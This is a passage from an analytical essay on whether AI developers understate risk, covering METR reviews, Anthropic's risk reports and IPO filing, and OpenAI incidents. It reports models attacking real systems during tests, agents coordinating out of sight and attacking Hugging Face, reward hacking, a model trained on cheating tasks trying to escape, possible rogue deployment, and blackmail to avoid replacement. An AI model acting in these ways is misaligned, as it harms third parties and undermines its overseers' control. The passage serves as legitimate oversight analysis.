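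If the best estimate is 1.97 and errors are equally likely in either direction, with a standard deviation of 0.3, there is about a 46% chance that the true figure is above 2. Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, so it would have put the chance somewhat lower. Even so, someone who read only "not yet by a factor of 2" wouldn't have learned how close the estimate was to the company's own warning line.

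METR then made its own estimate. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They used an index that combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, and it guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase.

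These figures don't show whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. If progress is twice as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast. But METR compared current progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when AI was probably already helping a little. Anthropic's threshold is measured against progress before that help began, so the full effect of AI should be larger than METR's comparison suggests.

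Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the online commenter dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that the data also fit quite well with a one-time jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before.

Readers can't easily choose between these interpretations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, as ETV Bharat's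 *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

Anthropic's estimates still seem to have been much better than those of informed outsiders. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up before it saw the data. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, while Anthropic had publicly estimated at least 1.5 in September. If METR's figure of about two is right, Anthropic came close thanks to its private information, even though its public summary in August was too reassuring.

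### Moving the thresholds

A company can keep a model below a threshold by underestimating the model's abilities or by changing the threshold. Anthropic's August report lists changes to two thresholds since the previous report, one for automated AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. The research threshold now requires "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress", according to Anthropic's policy as quoted in the LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information*.

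The weapons threshold used to cover models that give attackers significant help. It now covers only those that can in effect replace scarce human experts, according to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), a Russian news article. Under the new wording, a model that greatly sped up the work of a team of trained biologists might not count if the team still needed its own experts.

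Anthropic had admitted in February that its thresholds were ambiguous, and the August wording is more specific in both cases. METR could try to measure a doubling, and testers can check whether a group still needs an expert more easily than they can decide what counts as significant help.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz suspects that companies will disregard thresholds whenever they become inconvenient. If a model crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects any leading company to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects companies to act if a model is obviously dangerous but hasn't technically crossed a threshold. He would still prefer them to honor a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that the public ultimately has to trust Anthropic because the company can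 change the policy at any time.

The German banks could bias their estimates of default, but they couldn't change the formula that turned those estimates into required capital. Anthropic controls both the estimate and the rule. If it rated each new model against both the old and new wording for a year or two after a revision, outsiders could see whether a model stayed below the threshold because it was safe or because the threshold had changed.

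### Failures that earlier reports missed

In August, Anthropic also disclosed that the filters that block help with biological weapons had not worked from May 2025 to April 2026 on some platforms where contractors talk to models and rate the answers. According to the Russian article, about 50,000 contractors had held 133 million conversations there. A setting meant only for Anthropic's staff had turned off the filters and the logs, so the company's monitoring did not cover these conversations.

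Anthropic's February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. After finding the gap, the company used one of its models to search the conversations for signs of misuse. The search flagged 1,197 conversations, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Staff read 62 closely and found no clear malicious use. Anthropic wrote that finding the gap made it think other unknown problems were more likely, and it raised its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains.

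A small gap of this kind can make a risk estimate badly wrong. Suppose a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests, but 2% of all dangerous requests arrive through a platform where someone has switched the filter off. About 3% will get through, three times as many as the company would expect from testing the filter alone.

Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and had it review the August report. The review rated the report mostly candid, but described one section as more reassuring than the full record justified and criticized the omission of the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. The company trained the reviewer, so this was hardly an outside check, but it exposed weaknesses that a reader of the public version couldn't have found.

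Anthropic had also missed incidents that occurred during its own safety tests. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 test records, it announced that Claude models had broken into real computer systems on three occasions. The outside partner that built the tests had told the models they had no internet access, but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of records, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. Those records showed a fourth break-in, by an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026. A much larger search, of about 481 million records, found no others as serious.

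In its March review of Opus 4.6, METR wrote that it would have been less confident in the "very low" rating if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without major incidents. Two months earlier, an early version had broken into a real system during a test, and neither METR nor Anthropic knew. METR's statement about public use was still correct, but the case shows that a lack of known incidents can be the result of weak monitoring.

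Anthropic later found reason to doubt its claim that its training gave Opus 4.6 no significant incentive to develop dangerous goals. In April 2026, the company stopped changing its training tasks for about a month and reviewed them. More than 10% had faults, such as letting a model earn rewards by cheating, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*.

Anthropic then deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed or encouraged cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tried to escape from its test environment, attack internal systems and change how it earned rewards. It had behaved less dangerously before this training. The experiment used a concentrated set of faulty tasks, so it doesn't show that Opus 4.6 had such aims, but it does show that a company can misjudge even the incentives in its own training.

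### OpenAI, Google and Meta

METR has also assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside the companies could escape human control. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without people knowing.

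This is compatible with METR's view that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because a small group of unsupervised agents may be far from able to cause a catastrophe. METR also made its own assessment rather than reviewing ratings the companies had published, so its conclusion doesn't show whether Google or Meta had underestimated any risks.

OpenAI's assumptions failed more directly in July 2026, during a test of how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorized. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Kumari, OpenAI said the models had become fixated on solving the test and had tried to access information about it.

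OpenAI had misjudged how well it had isolated the agents, and it took about a week after the attack ended to find out that they were responsible. On July 19, agents in a related test broke into OpenAI's own research systems, according to an OpenAI report that dprkay cites. METR's warning in May therefore looks more accurate than OpenAI's confidence in its test environment, although METR qualified the warning with "plausibly", so few outcomes could have proved it wrong.

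Outside testers have made similar mistakes. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the real internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, according to ITmedia. The institute later tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with some safeguards switched off. In a full simulation, the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, The Next Web reported in September. This doesn't show that OpenAI had underestimated the risk.

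David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in October 2026 and has criticized the company. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes him as saying that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". He was criticizing their culture rather than correcting a particular risk rating.

### Errors and decisions on the cautious side

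Developers sometimes overestimate a danger. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at secretly completing a suspicious task while doing ordinary work. It later told METR that the experiment was flawed and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about the model, but thought it slightly more likely that Anthropic's other experiments had undetected errors.

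Companies have also chosen caution when they were unsure. OpenAI's safety framework has two levels for dangerous abilities, "High" and "Critical". In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the model's system card. In August it said it "cannot rule out" that its Astra model had reached the Critical level, and in September it confirmed the Critical rating and restricted access to the model's most dangerous abilities. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within its authorized tasks in internal tests. Anthropic discarded three days of training on one of its models in February after seeing signs of cheating, according to ITmedia.

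The companies lost time or revenue because of these decisions, but they didn't necessarily overestimate the risk. Suppose extra safeguards cost $10 million, and leaving them out of a model that needs them loses $90 million on average. A company should then add them whenever the chance that the model needs them is above about 11%. If it added them each time the chance was 20%, they would turn out to be unnecessary four times out of five, even though its estimates were right.

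Unnecessary caution is also hard to detect. An incident may reveal that a company overrated a safeguard, but if the company withholds a model, nothing happens whether the model is harmless or dangerous. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have caused harm if released.

### How much the comparisons can establish

The table groups the main comparisons by the direction of the disagreement.

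| Direction | Developer's judgment | What the check found |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Anthropic, October 2025: misalignment risk from Opus 4 is very low | METR agreed but found some claims overconfident |
| Agreement | Anthropic, early 2026: misalignment risk from Opus 4.6 is very low | METR agreed but found the evidence on its abilities thin |
| Agreement | Anthropic, August 2026: misalignment risk is low | METR agreed but questioned the method, according to Mowshowitz |
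| Developer too reassuring | Anthropic, August 2026: AI has not yet doubled the speed of research | METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold, but agreed that the risk was low |
| Developer too reassuring | Anthropic, February 2026: no mention of contractor platforms as a risk | Anthropic found that filters there had been off for 11 months |
| Developer too reassuring | Anthropic, July 2026: its models had broken into real systems three times | Anthropic found a fourth case while preparing records for METR |
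| Developer too reassuring | OpenAI, July 2026: agents in a test are isolated | The agents communicated and attacked Hugging Face |
| Developer too alarming | Anthropic, early 2026: Opus 4.6 is much better at hiding side tasks | Anthropic found flaws that had probably inflated the result |
| Unknown | OpenAI, 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High, GPT-6.1 Astra withheld | An outcome can't easily show whether the caution was necessary |

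Four of the five clear errors understated the danger. If errors were equally likely in both directions, at least four out of five would understate it about 19% of the time. The sample is also skewed toward underestimates, because reviewers of safety reports mainly look for overconfidence and incidents reveal underestimates far more often than overestimates. The five cases therefore can't prove that developers are biased, let alone show how large the bias is. They do show that Anthropic and OpenAI made serious mistakes about their own safeguards despite holding all the records. Anthropic itself found three of the five errors, though it found one of them only because it was preparing records for an outsider.

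METR's agreement with Anthropic's ratings is also limited evidence that the ratings are accurate. "Low" has no fixed meaning, so one organization might use it for a chance of 1 in 100 and the other for 1 in 10,000. METR relied heavily on data from Anthropic, so a fault in the data could mislead both. Anthropic, which invited METR's review and could redact it, may also judge its risks more accurately than companies that don't invite outside reviewers.

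More specific forecasts would make future reviews more informative. In its March review, METR complained that Anthropic had made few falsifiable predictions about long tasks. Before a release, a developer could record its estimate of the chance that its model will complete each of 50 such tasks. An outsider could then test the model on the tasks and count the successes.

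## How can sincere optimism be told from concealment?

Comparing a developer's recorded forecasts with what happened could show that its risk estimates run low, but not whether the developer believed them. A company that sincerely underestimates a danger publishes the same reassuring figure as one engaged in strategic concealment, which means knowing that the risk is higher than it claims and withholding or slanting the evidence.

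Suppose the company in the hospital example announces that its agent has a 5% chance of causing the accident, when the true chance is 15%. Admitting the true figure would cost it $3 million in sales. If lying carries a $20 million fine and a 30% chance of detection, the lie would cost $6 million on average, so managers who know the true figure have good reason to admit it. But if they believe the 5% figure, they don't think they are lying, and the fine gives them no reason to change it.

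Better evidence may correct a company's honest mistake, but a company that is concealing the risk already has that evidence. Under strict liability, a concealer that can pay for the whole loss will quietly buy the $3 million round of testing, while managers who believe the 5% estimate would skip it. But the concealer has more reason to hide the records that a victim would need in court.

One accident doesn't prove that a company's risk estimate was wrong. If a regulator that can't tell sincere optimism from concealment fined every company that had an accident, it would also fine companies that had judged the risk correctly.

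### Between believing and lying

Some companies practise wilful ignorance, avoiding information because they suspect what it would be. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a rival's deep fryer and asked a lawyer to check for conflicting patents without telling him about the copying. He found none. The US Supreme Court treated this as equivalent to knowledge, because the company believed there was a high probability of a patent and deliberately avoided learning of it. A company that never thinks of running a test doesn't meet that standard.

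In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) showed how readily people use ignorance as an excuse. Students could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave $5, and 74% chose the equal split. Other students saw only their own payoffs but could click a button to see the stranger's for free, and about 44% didn't click. When the stranger's payoffs were in fact the same as before, only 38% chose the equal split.

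A developer can decide not to test whether its agent attacks networks outside its task, and then truthfully say it has seen no evidence of such attacks. Liability can add to the temptation not to test, since a victim's lawyer could use the results against the developer.

A company can also learn of a danger and not write it down. In 2014 General Motors recalled millions of cars because a faulty ignition switch could shut off the engine and disable the airbags. Anton Valukas, the lawyer who investigated for the company's board, reported that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they thought the company's lawyers didn't want any, though he found no lawyer who had said so. In a 2008 presentation, the company had also told staff to avoid words such as "defect" and "dangerous". Managers who later search files like these can sincerely report finding no warning. Records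 can also be missing by accident, as when a mistaken setting turned off Anthropic's logs on its contractor platforms.

People may persuade themselves before they persuade others. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, gave people a difficult intelligence test and told half of them that they could later earn money by convincing others they had done well. That half were more confident of their results than the rest, even in private answers. The experimenters also raised some people's confidence at random, and those people were more convincing face to face. A company can gain the same advantage without self-deception by having its most optimistic employee speak for it.

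### When silence counts as bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that, under some conditions, customers can treat a company's silence as bad news without knowing what the company believes. This pushes companies to disclose what they know, an effect economists call unraveling.

Suppose three firms sell agents with accident risks of 2%, 6% and 10%. Each firm has proof of its own figure, which it can publish or withhold but can't fake. Customers know the three figures but not which firm has which, and they pay more for a safer agent.

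| Firms still silent | Risk customers assume for each | Firm that gains by speaking |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 6% | The 2% firm |
| The 6% and 10% firms | 8% | The 6% firm |
| The 10% firm | 10% | None |

The most dangerous firm can stay silent, but customers work out its risk anyway.

This stops working if customers don't know whether a firm has any results to hide, as Dye (1985) showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. Suppose each firm's risk is equally likely to be 2%, 6% or 10%, and there is a 50% chance that it never tested its agent. A silent firm might be untested, with an average risk of 6%, or it might be hiding a result of 10%. Untested firms outnumber those hiding a result by three to one, so customers estimate a silent firm's risk at 7%. A firm with a 6% result will still publish it, but one with a 10% result will stay silent, because customers will then estimate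 its risk at only 7%.

Readers of a system card face the same problem. If the card doesn't cover how an agent behaves on other people's networks, they can't tell whether the developer didn't test this or tested it and disliked the result.

A law that made firms publish every result they had could make this worse, according to *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985). Customers would then take silence as proof that a firm hadn't tested, and would assume a risk of 6%. Test results also average 6%, so a firm would gain nothing on average by paying for a test, and lawmakers would have to require testing as well.

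Unraveling also fails if firms can't prove their claims. All three would then claim 2%, and customers would ignore the claims. Partial proof can also mislead. If a dangerous agent has a 20% chance of passing any one test by luck, a firm that runs ten independent tests has an 89% chance of at least one pass it can publish.

Finally, the audience has to notice what is missing. Film studios sometimes release movies without showing them to critics first. In a study of 1,303 films, *To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) linked this practice to 10% to 30% higher US box office revenue, after controlling for quality. Apparently some moviegoers didn't take the missing reviews as a warning.

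### What insiders do with their own money

Insiders who privately expect a disaster should protect themselves from it. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) used this idea in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* to study 400 mid-level managers in securitization, the business of packaging mortgages into investments. They compared the managers' home purchases and sales with those of 400 stock analysts and 400 lawyers who didn't work in real estate.

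If the managers had known in 2004 to 2006 that house prices were about to collapse, they could have sold their homes or put off buying. On average they did neither, and some groups were especially aggressive in buying second homes or moving to more expensive ones. The managers knew a great deal about mortgages and still seem to have believed in the housing market. However, the study doesn't cover top executives, and a manager could have trusted house prices in general while knowing that a particular package contained bad loans.

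This test fits AI less well. The managers' homes lost value when the market fell, but if an AI company's agent deletes a hospital's records, its executive loses money only if the company has to pay. If she sells shares, she may only be diversifying. Outsiders could learn more from whether the company gives its agent as much freedom with its own payroll and customer databases as it recommends to customers.

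### What they write to one another

Internal forecasts can show that a company had better estimates than it gave the public. *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares projections that the oil company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with later temperatures. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the method. The average projected warming was 0.20°C per decade, about the same as independent researchers predicted. Yet in 1999 the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, dismissed climate projections as speculation or the product of unproven models.

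*Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) found that 80% of the company's internal documents acknowledged human-caused climate change. Only 12% of its paid newspaper editorials did so, while 81% expressed doubt.

This is stronger evidence of concealment than a wrong forecast would be, because the company's own scientists had made accurate forecasts. But it doesn't show what Raymond believed, since he may have distrusted his scientists. They had also published much of their work in journals, so the company didn't keep the science secret.

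A company can have an innocent reason for using different figures in public and internally. New York's attorney general accused ExxonMobil of misleading investors by using one set of estimates of future carbon costs in public and another in its own planning. In 2019, a judge rejected the claim after a trial, finding that the two sets served different purposes.

### Whether the incentive moves the estimate

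Researchers can also check whether estimates change with the incentive while the facts stay the same, as happened with the German banks' default estimates. But such a change doesn't show whether the bankers believed their estimates.

A bias is more likely to be sincere if it persists when people are rewarded for accuracy, as it did in the experiment with private company valuations. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied international debating competitions, where organizers randomly assign experienced debaters to one side of a question. The debaters answered factual questions about the topic and could earn money for accuracy. Their answers leaned toward their assigned side, even after they had heard the opposing arguments for an hour and even when the reward was increased tenfold.

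The debaters' bias therefore looks sincere, though it was smaller than in laboratory studies. This test would work better on the employees who write the first draft of a risk report than on an executive with a large shareholding, because researchers could not afford to pay the executive enough to make the test convincing.

### How US securities law treats belief

Investors often sue companies over opinions and predictions that turned out to be wrong, so US courts have had to decide when it matters whether the company believed what it said. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors it believed its contracts with drug makers were legal. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a share-offering document isn't a false statement of fact merely because it is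 wrong.

The company can still be liable if it didn't hold the opinion, or if the opinion was misleading because the company left out facts about its inquiry or knowledge. For example, investors may assume that a company consulted a lawyer before it called its conduct lawful. The company doesn't have to mention every fact that points the other way. The rule covers some wilful ignorance, because a company that states in a prospectus that it believes its AI agent is safe implies that it has investigated the agent's safety.

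Predictions get more protection under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements such as revenue forecasts. In private lawsuits, the safe harbor protects a company if it labels the statement as a prediction and adds meaningful warnings, or if the investor can't prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. Many courts therefore protect a prediction with meaningful warnings whatever the speaker believed. The safe harbor doesn't apply to a company's initial public offering.

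An investor suing for securities fraud under the main federal rule must prove intent to deceive. Lower courts also accept recklessness, which roughly means ignoring a danger of misleading people that was so obvious the speaker must have been aware of it. To avoid early dismissal, the investor must allege facts that make guilty intent at least as plausible as any innocent explanation (*Tellabs v. Makor*, 2007). In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the rule's ban on misleading statements covers half-truths but not pure silence. A company hiding a risk is therefore often safer saying nothing than offering reassurance, unless another law requires it to speak.

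### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

On June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It was researching medical spending for an internal test and retrieved data that wasn't public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents that the government gave to parliament in November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tips from the public.

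OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, which suggests weak monitoring. It could have concealed the breach only during the 29 or more days between the internal record and the email. By then it knew about the break-in, so it could only have been optimistic about how urgent the matter was. Meanwhile, anyone else who found the flaw could still exploit it, and the portal stayed online until September 15.

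OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized at a parliamentary hearing on October 6 and called the response "not good enough", The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports. He said the company had learned to inform people even when it has only partial information.

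Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Services Australia didn't know that OpenAI had anything to report, so it had no reason to find silence suspicious. A company determined to hide the breach could have said nothing. OpenAI also said in the email that the model had run instructions on the server and read internal files, and offered supporting evidence.

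But OpenAI may have expected the story to come out. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, OpenAI had chosen not to disclose its agents' hijacking of a German-language wiki until Reuters reported it. The Reuters report appeared at most about a week before the email to Australia. The timing could be a coincidence, since OpenAI was reviewing many incidents at once and has now notified more than 100 organizations.

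A developer's wish to check the facts before disclosing a problem can be sincere. Services Australia itself took five days to confirm the flaw, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. But the agency took the portal offline the same day it confirmed the flaw. OpenAI had taken about 19 business days to email Services Australia, longer than it later considered reasonable. By September 18, news reports said it would publish incidents within six business days once they were ready for disclosure, or within 12 if they needed a minor investigation.

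Anthropic has also been slow to report an incident. On July 18, one of its models sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, and the company did not tell the police until October, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. The White House said that Anthropic discovered its incidents on government systems in late September. If the tip was among them, most of the delay came from Anthropic's failure to notice it.

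The tabled documents are mainly the Australian government's, so they don't establish what OpenAI's staff were doing between August 12 and September 10. OpenAI's internal messages might show that engineers were still working out which files the agent had read, or that a finished report was waiting for a lawyer's approval. If OpenAI's other notifications consistently took longer when the recipient could embarrass it, even when the incidents were equally complicated, that would suggest that its interests influenced the delays.

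### Anthropic's letter to Congress

The dispute over Anthropic's letter is about an explanation rather than a delay. When the company first disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during tests, it called this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software through which a model acts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reached this judgment because the models had wrongly been told they had no internet access and their written reasoning mostly treated the targets as simulated. The post also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had kept attacking a company after recognizing that it was real.

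On August 10, Casar (2026) and 21 other members of Congress challenged this explanation. They pointed to Anthropic's own finding that a model's written reasoning often omits what drives its behavior, and asked whether the company had tested its conclusion in any other way.

On August 24, Anthropic replied that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", according to Nathan Calvin's list of criticisms, which Mowshowitz reproduces. A week later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic rejected the idea that the incidents were "operational issues alone". It named two alignment problems: the models may have interpreted evidence to fit their belief that they were in a simulation, and they were willing to do harm to finish a task.

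In September, Anthropic (2026) withdrew its July interpretation and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models wrote. Its researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the targets were real. If the model had attacked because it believed the targets were simulated, these signs should have reduced the attack. They made little difference until the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers changed the evidence and kept the goal the same, the reverse of the debating study.

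The case for concealment rests on the short time between the two August statements. In a second letter, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had mentioned follow-up experiments in its reply but said very little about their results. Congress can regulate Anthropic, so the company had a reason to prefer the milder account in that reply. Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, reportedly said that the statement in the reply was a mistake and didn't reflect the company's best understanding. If so, somebody at the company had a more accurate view than the statement gave, though not necessarily whoever wrote the reply.

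However, Anthropic itself published the harsher account, where any member of Congress could read it. Its reply also included damaging facts. Casar quotes the company as admitting that Mythos 5 correctly recognized that its action would be a real attack if the environment were real, then "convinced itself" that it was in a simulation.

The disputed sentence may be literally true, because the September assessment still found no goals beyond the assigned tasks. But a reader would probably have concluded that the models themselves were not at fault. Although *Omnicare* doesn't govern letters to Congress, its reasoning applies to this one: an opinion can mislead if it leaves out what the speaker knows about its basis.

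Calvin says that Anthropic later walked the statement back, and Mowshowitz says that Amodei agreed the company could have handled it better. Neither explains how the sentence came about. The writers may have known of unfavorable results and left them out, or believed that the results didn't change the overall picture. Or they may have carelessly copied the July explanation without asking the researchers. To choose between these possibilities, an investigator would need to know which results Anthropic had by August 24 and whether the writers had seen them.

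## What have AI companies told investors about the dangers of their products?

A company that sells shares must also describe its risks to investors, who can sue if the description misleads them. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed a Form S-1, the document a company gives the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares to the public. Of the form's 335 pages, 93 describe risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The form is imperfect evidence of what Anthropic's executives and directors believe about their models. They sign it and can be liable for errors in it, but they also have legal reasons to list a danger whatever they believe.

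### Why companies list so many risks

SEC rules require a section called "Risk Factors", in which a company describes the main risks of buying its shares. Outside lawyers usually draft it with the company's managers. Wilson Sonsini worked on Anthropic's offering, and Cooley and Wachtell are working on OpenAI's, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*. The SEC reviews these filings but doesn't vouch for them. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has ruled on its accuracy or adequacy.

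If the document leaves out an important fact and is misleading as a result, people who bought the shares can sue without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. They have little reason to sue over a warning that proved unnecessary, and adding a warning costs the company much less than a lawsuit. Suppose a paragraph about a remote danger would reduce demand for the shares by $100,000, while leaving it out would add a 1% chance of a $50 million settlement. Including it would save the company $400,000 on average, even if every manager thinks the danger is negligible.

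Outsiders therefore learn little about what a company believes from a general warning. Suppose lawyers would include a warning of catastrophe 95% of the time when managers think the danger is serious and 80% of the time when they think it is remote. An outsider who considered both views equally likely would, after reading the warning, raise the chance that the managers think the danger is serious only from 50% to 54%. Journalists could write such a warning without any private information. In September, weeks before Anthropic's filing, Semafor published a mock risk factor for an AI company. It began with a statement that there was no guarantee that the company's products would not cause civilization to collapse.

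Statements about past events are more informative, because a company can get into trouble for describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2019, Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had told investors its users' data might be misused when it already knew that a developer had misused it. Investors can also check a risk factor that reports a specific incident.

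### What Anthropic told investors

In the most quoted passage of its IPO filing, Anthropic reports concerns that advanced AI systems "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse them or let them operate with a high degree of autonomy, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that the company attributes these concerns to people "within our organization" as well as to researchers, regulators and others outside it. Anthropic does not say in the passage how likely it thinks a catastrophe is, and its statement would be true even if its managers thought the concerns were mistaken.

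Anthropic also says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes this admission and another about the company's research. Claude models write a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. A model with bad aims could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into later models. Such flaws could be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News.

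The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), published a month before the public filing, reports that a draft of the prospectus also warned that Anthropic found safety hard to assess, partly because models behave unexpectedly and may be aware of being monitored.

Anthropic also warns that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) connects this warning with the company's statement that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models. The company adds that autonomous models may work too fast for human reviewers to keep up. It may also discover some abilities only after release, when it would have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense, according to The New Republic's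 *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

In the most specific disclosure, Anthropic told investors that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during safety tests. Mills reports that in one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more passwords, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. This is a narrow reassurance, since Anthropic had written in August that its models were willing to do harm to finish a task.

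News reports disagree about whether Anthropic described blackmail to investors as a past event or a future one. According to Mills, it said that AI models, including its own, have already behaved in ways that resemble blackmail. IBTimes UK says the warning is about advanced future systems and that Anthropic doesn't claim Claude behaves this way now. Anthropic had reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4, in a test with a fictional scenario, tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, so describing blackmail as a past event would be accurate, at least for tests.

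### Who would pay, and for what

Anthropic says it may be unable to insure itself adequately. After a catastrophe caused by AI, any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, might lack the "capacity or expertise" to cover the harm, the company warns, according to CBS News. Anthropic also expects that customers may sue it over harm done by agents the customers set up and supervised. IBTimes UK reports that the company lists bodily injury and the release of hazardous substances among the possible consequences.

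The insurance warning is about the company's finances, but it also suggests that victims of a large enough accident would not be paid in full. A prospectus does not have to discuss the victims' losses at length. The company in the earlier example could pay for only a tenth of a disaster. It would have to tell investors about their own expected loss of $5 billion, but about the other $45 billion only to the extent that it affected them.

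Anthropic's warnings follow this pattern. In several passages that Mint quotes, the company ends by warning that the danger "could adversely affect our business". In one of them, it says that an accident caused by another developer's model could bring public backlash and strict regulation for the whole industry. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company says little about the risks to everyone else, and thinks that AI needs a second kind of prospectus.

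In the draft, Anthropic also described safety spending as a business risk, telling investors that the returns were unclear and that it had to keep releasing models to stay competitive, according to The Straits Times. On the cover of the S-1, Anthropic states that it is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against a public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. The directors can therefore legally spend money on safety that shareholders never get back, though they decide how much.

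### Did the public hear the same thing?

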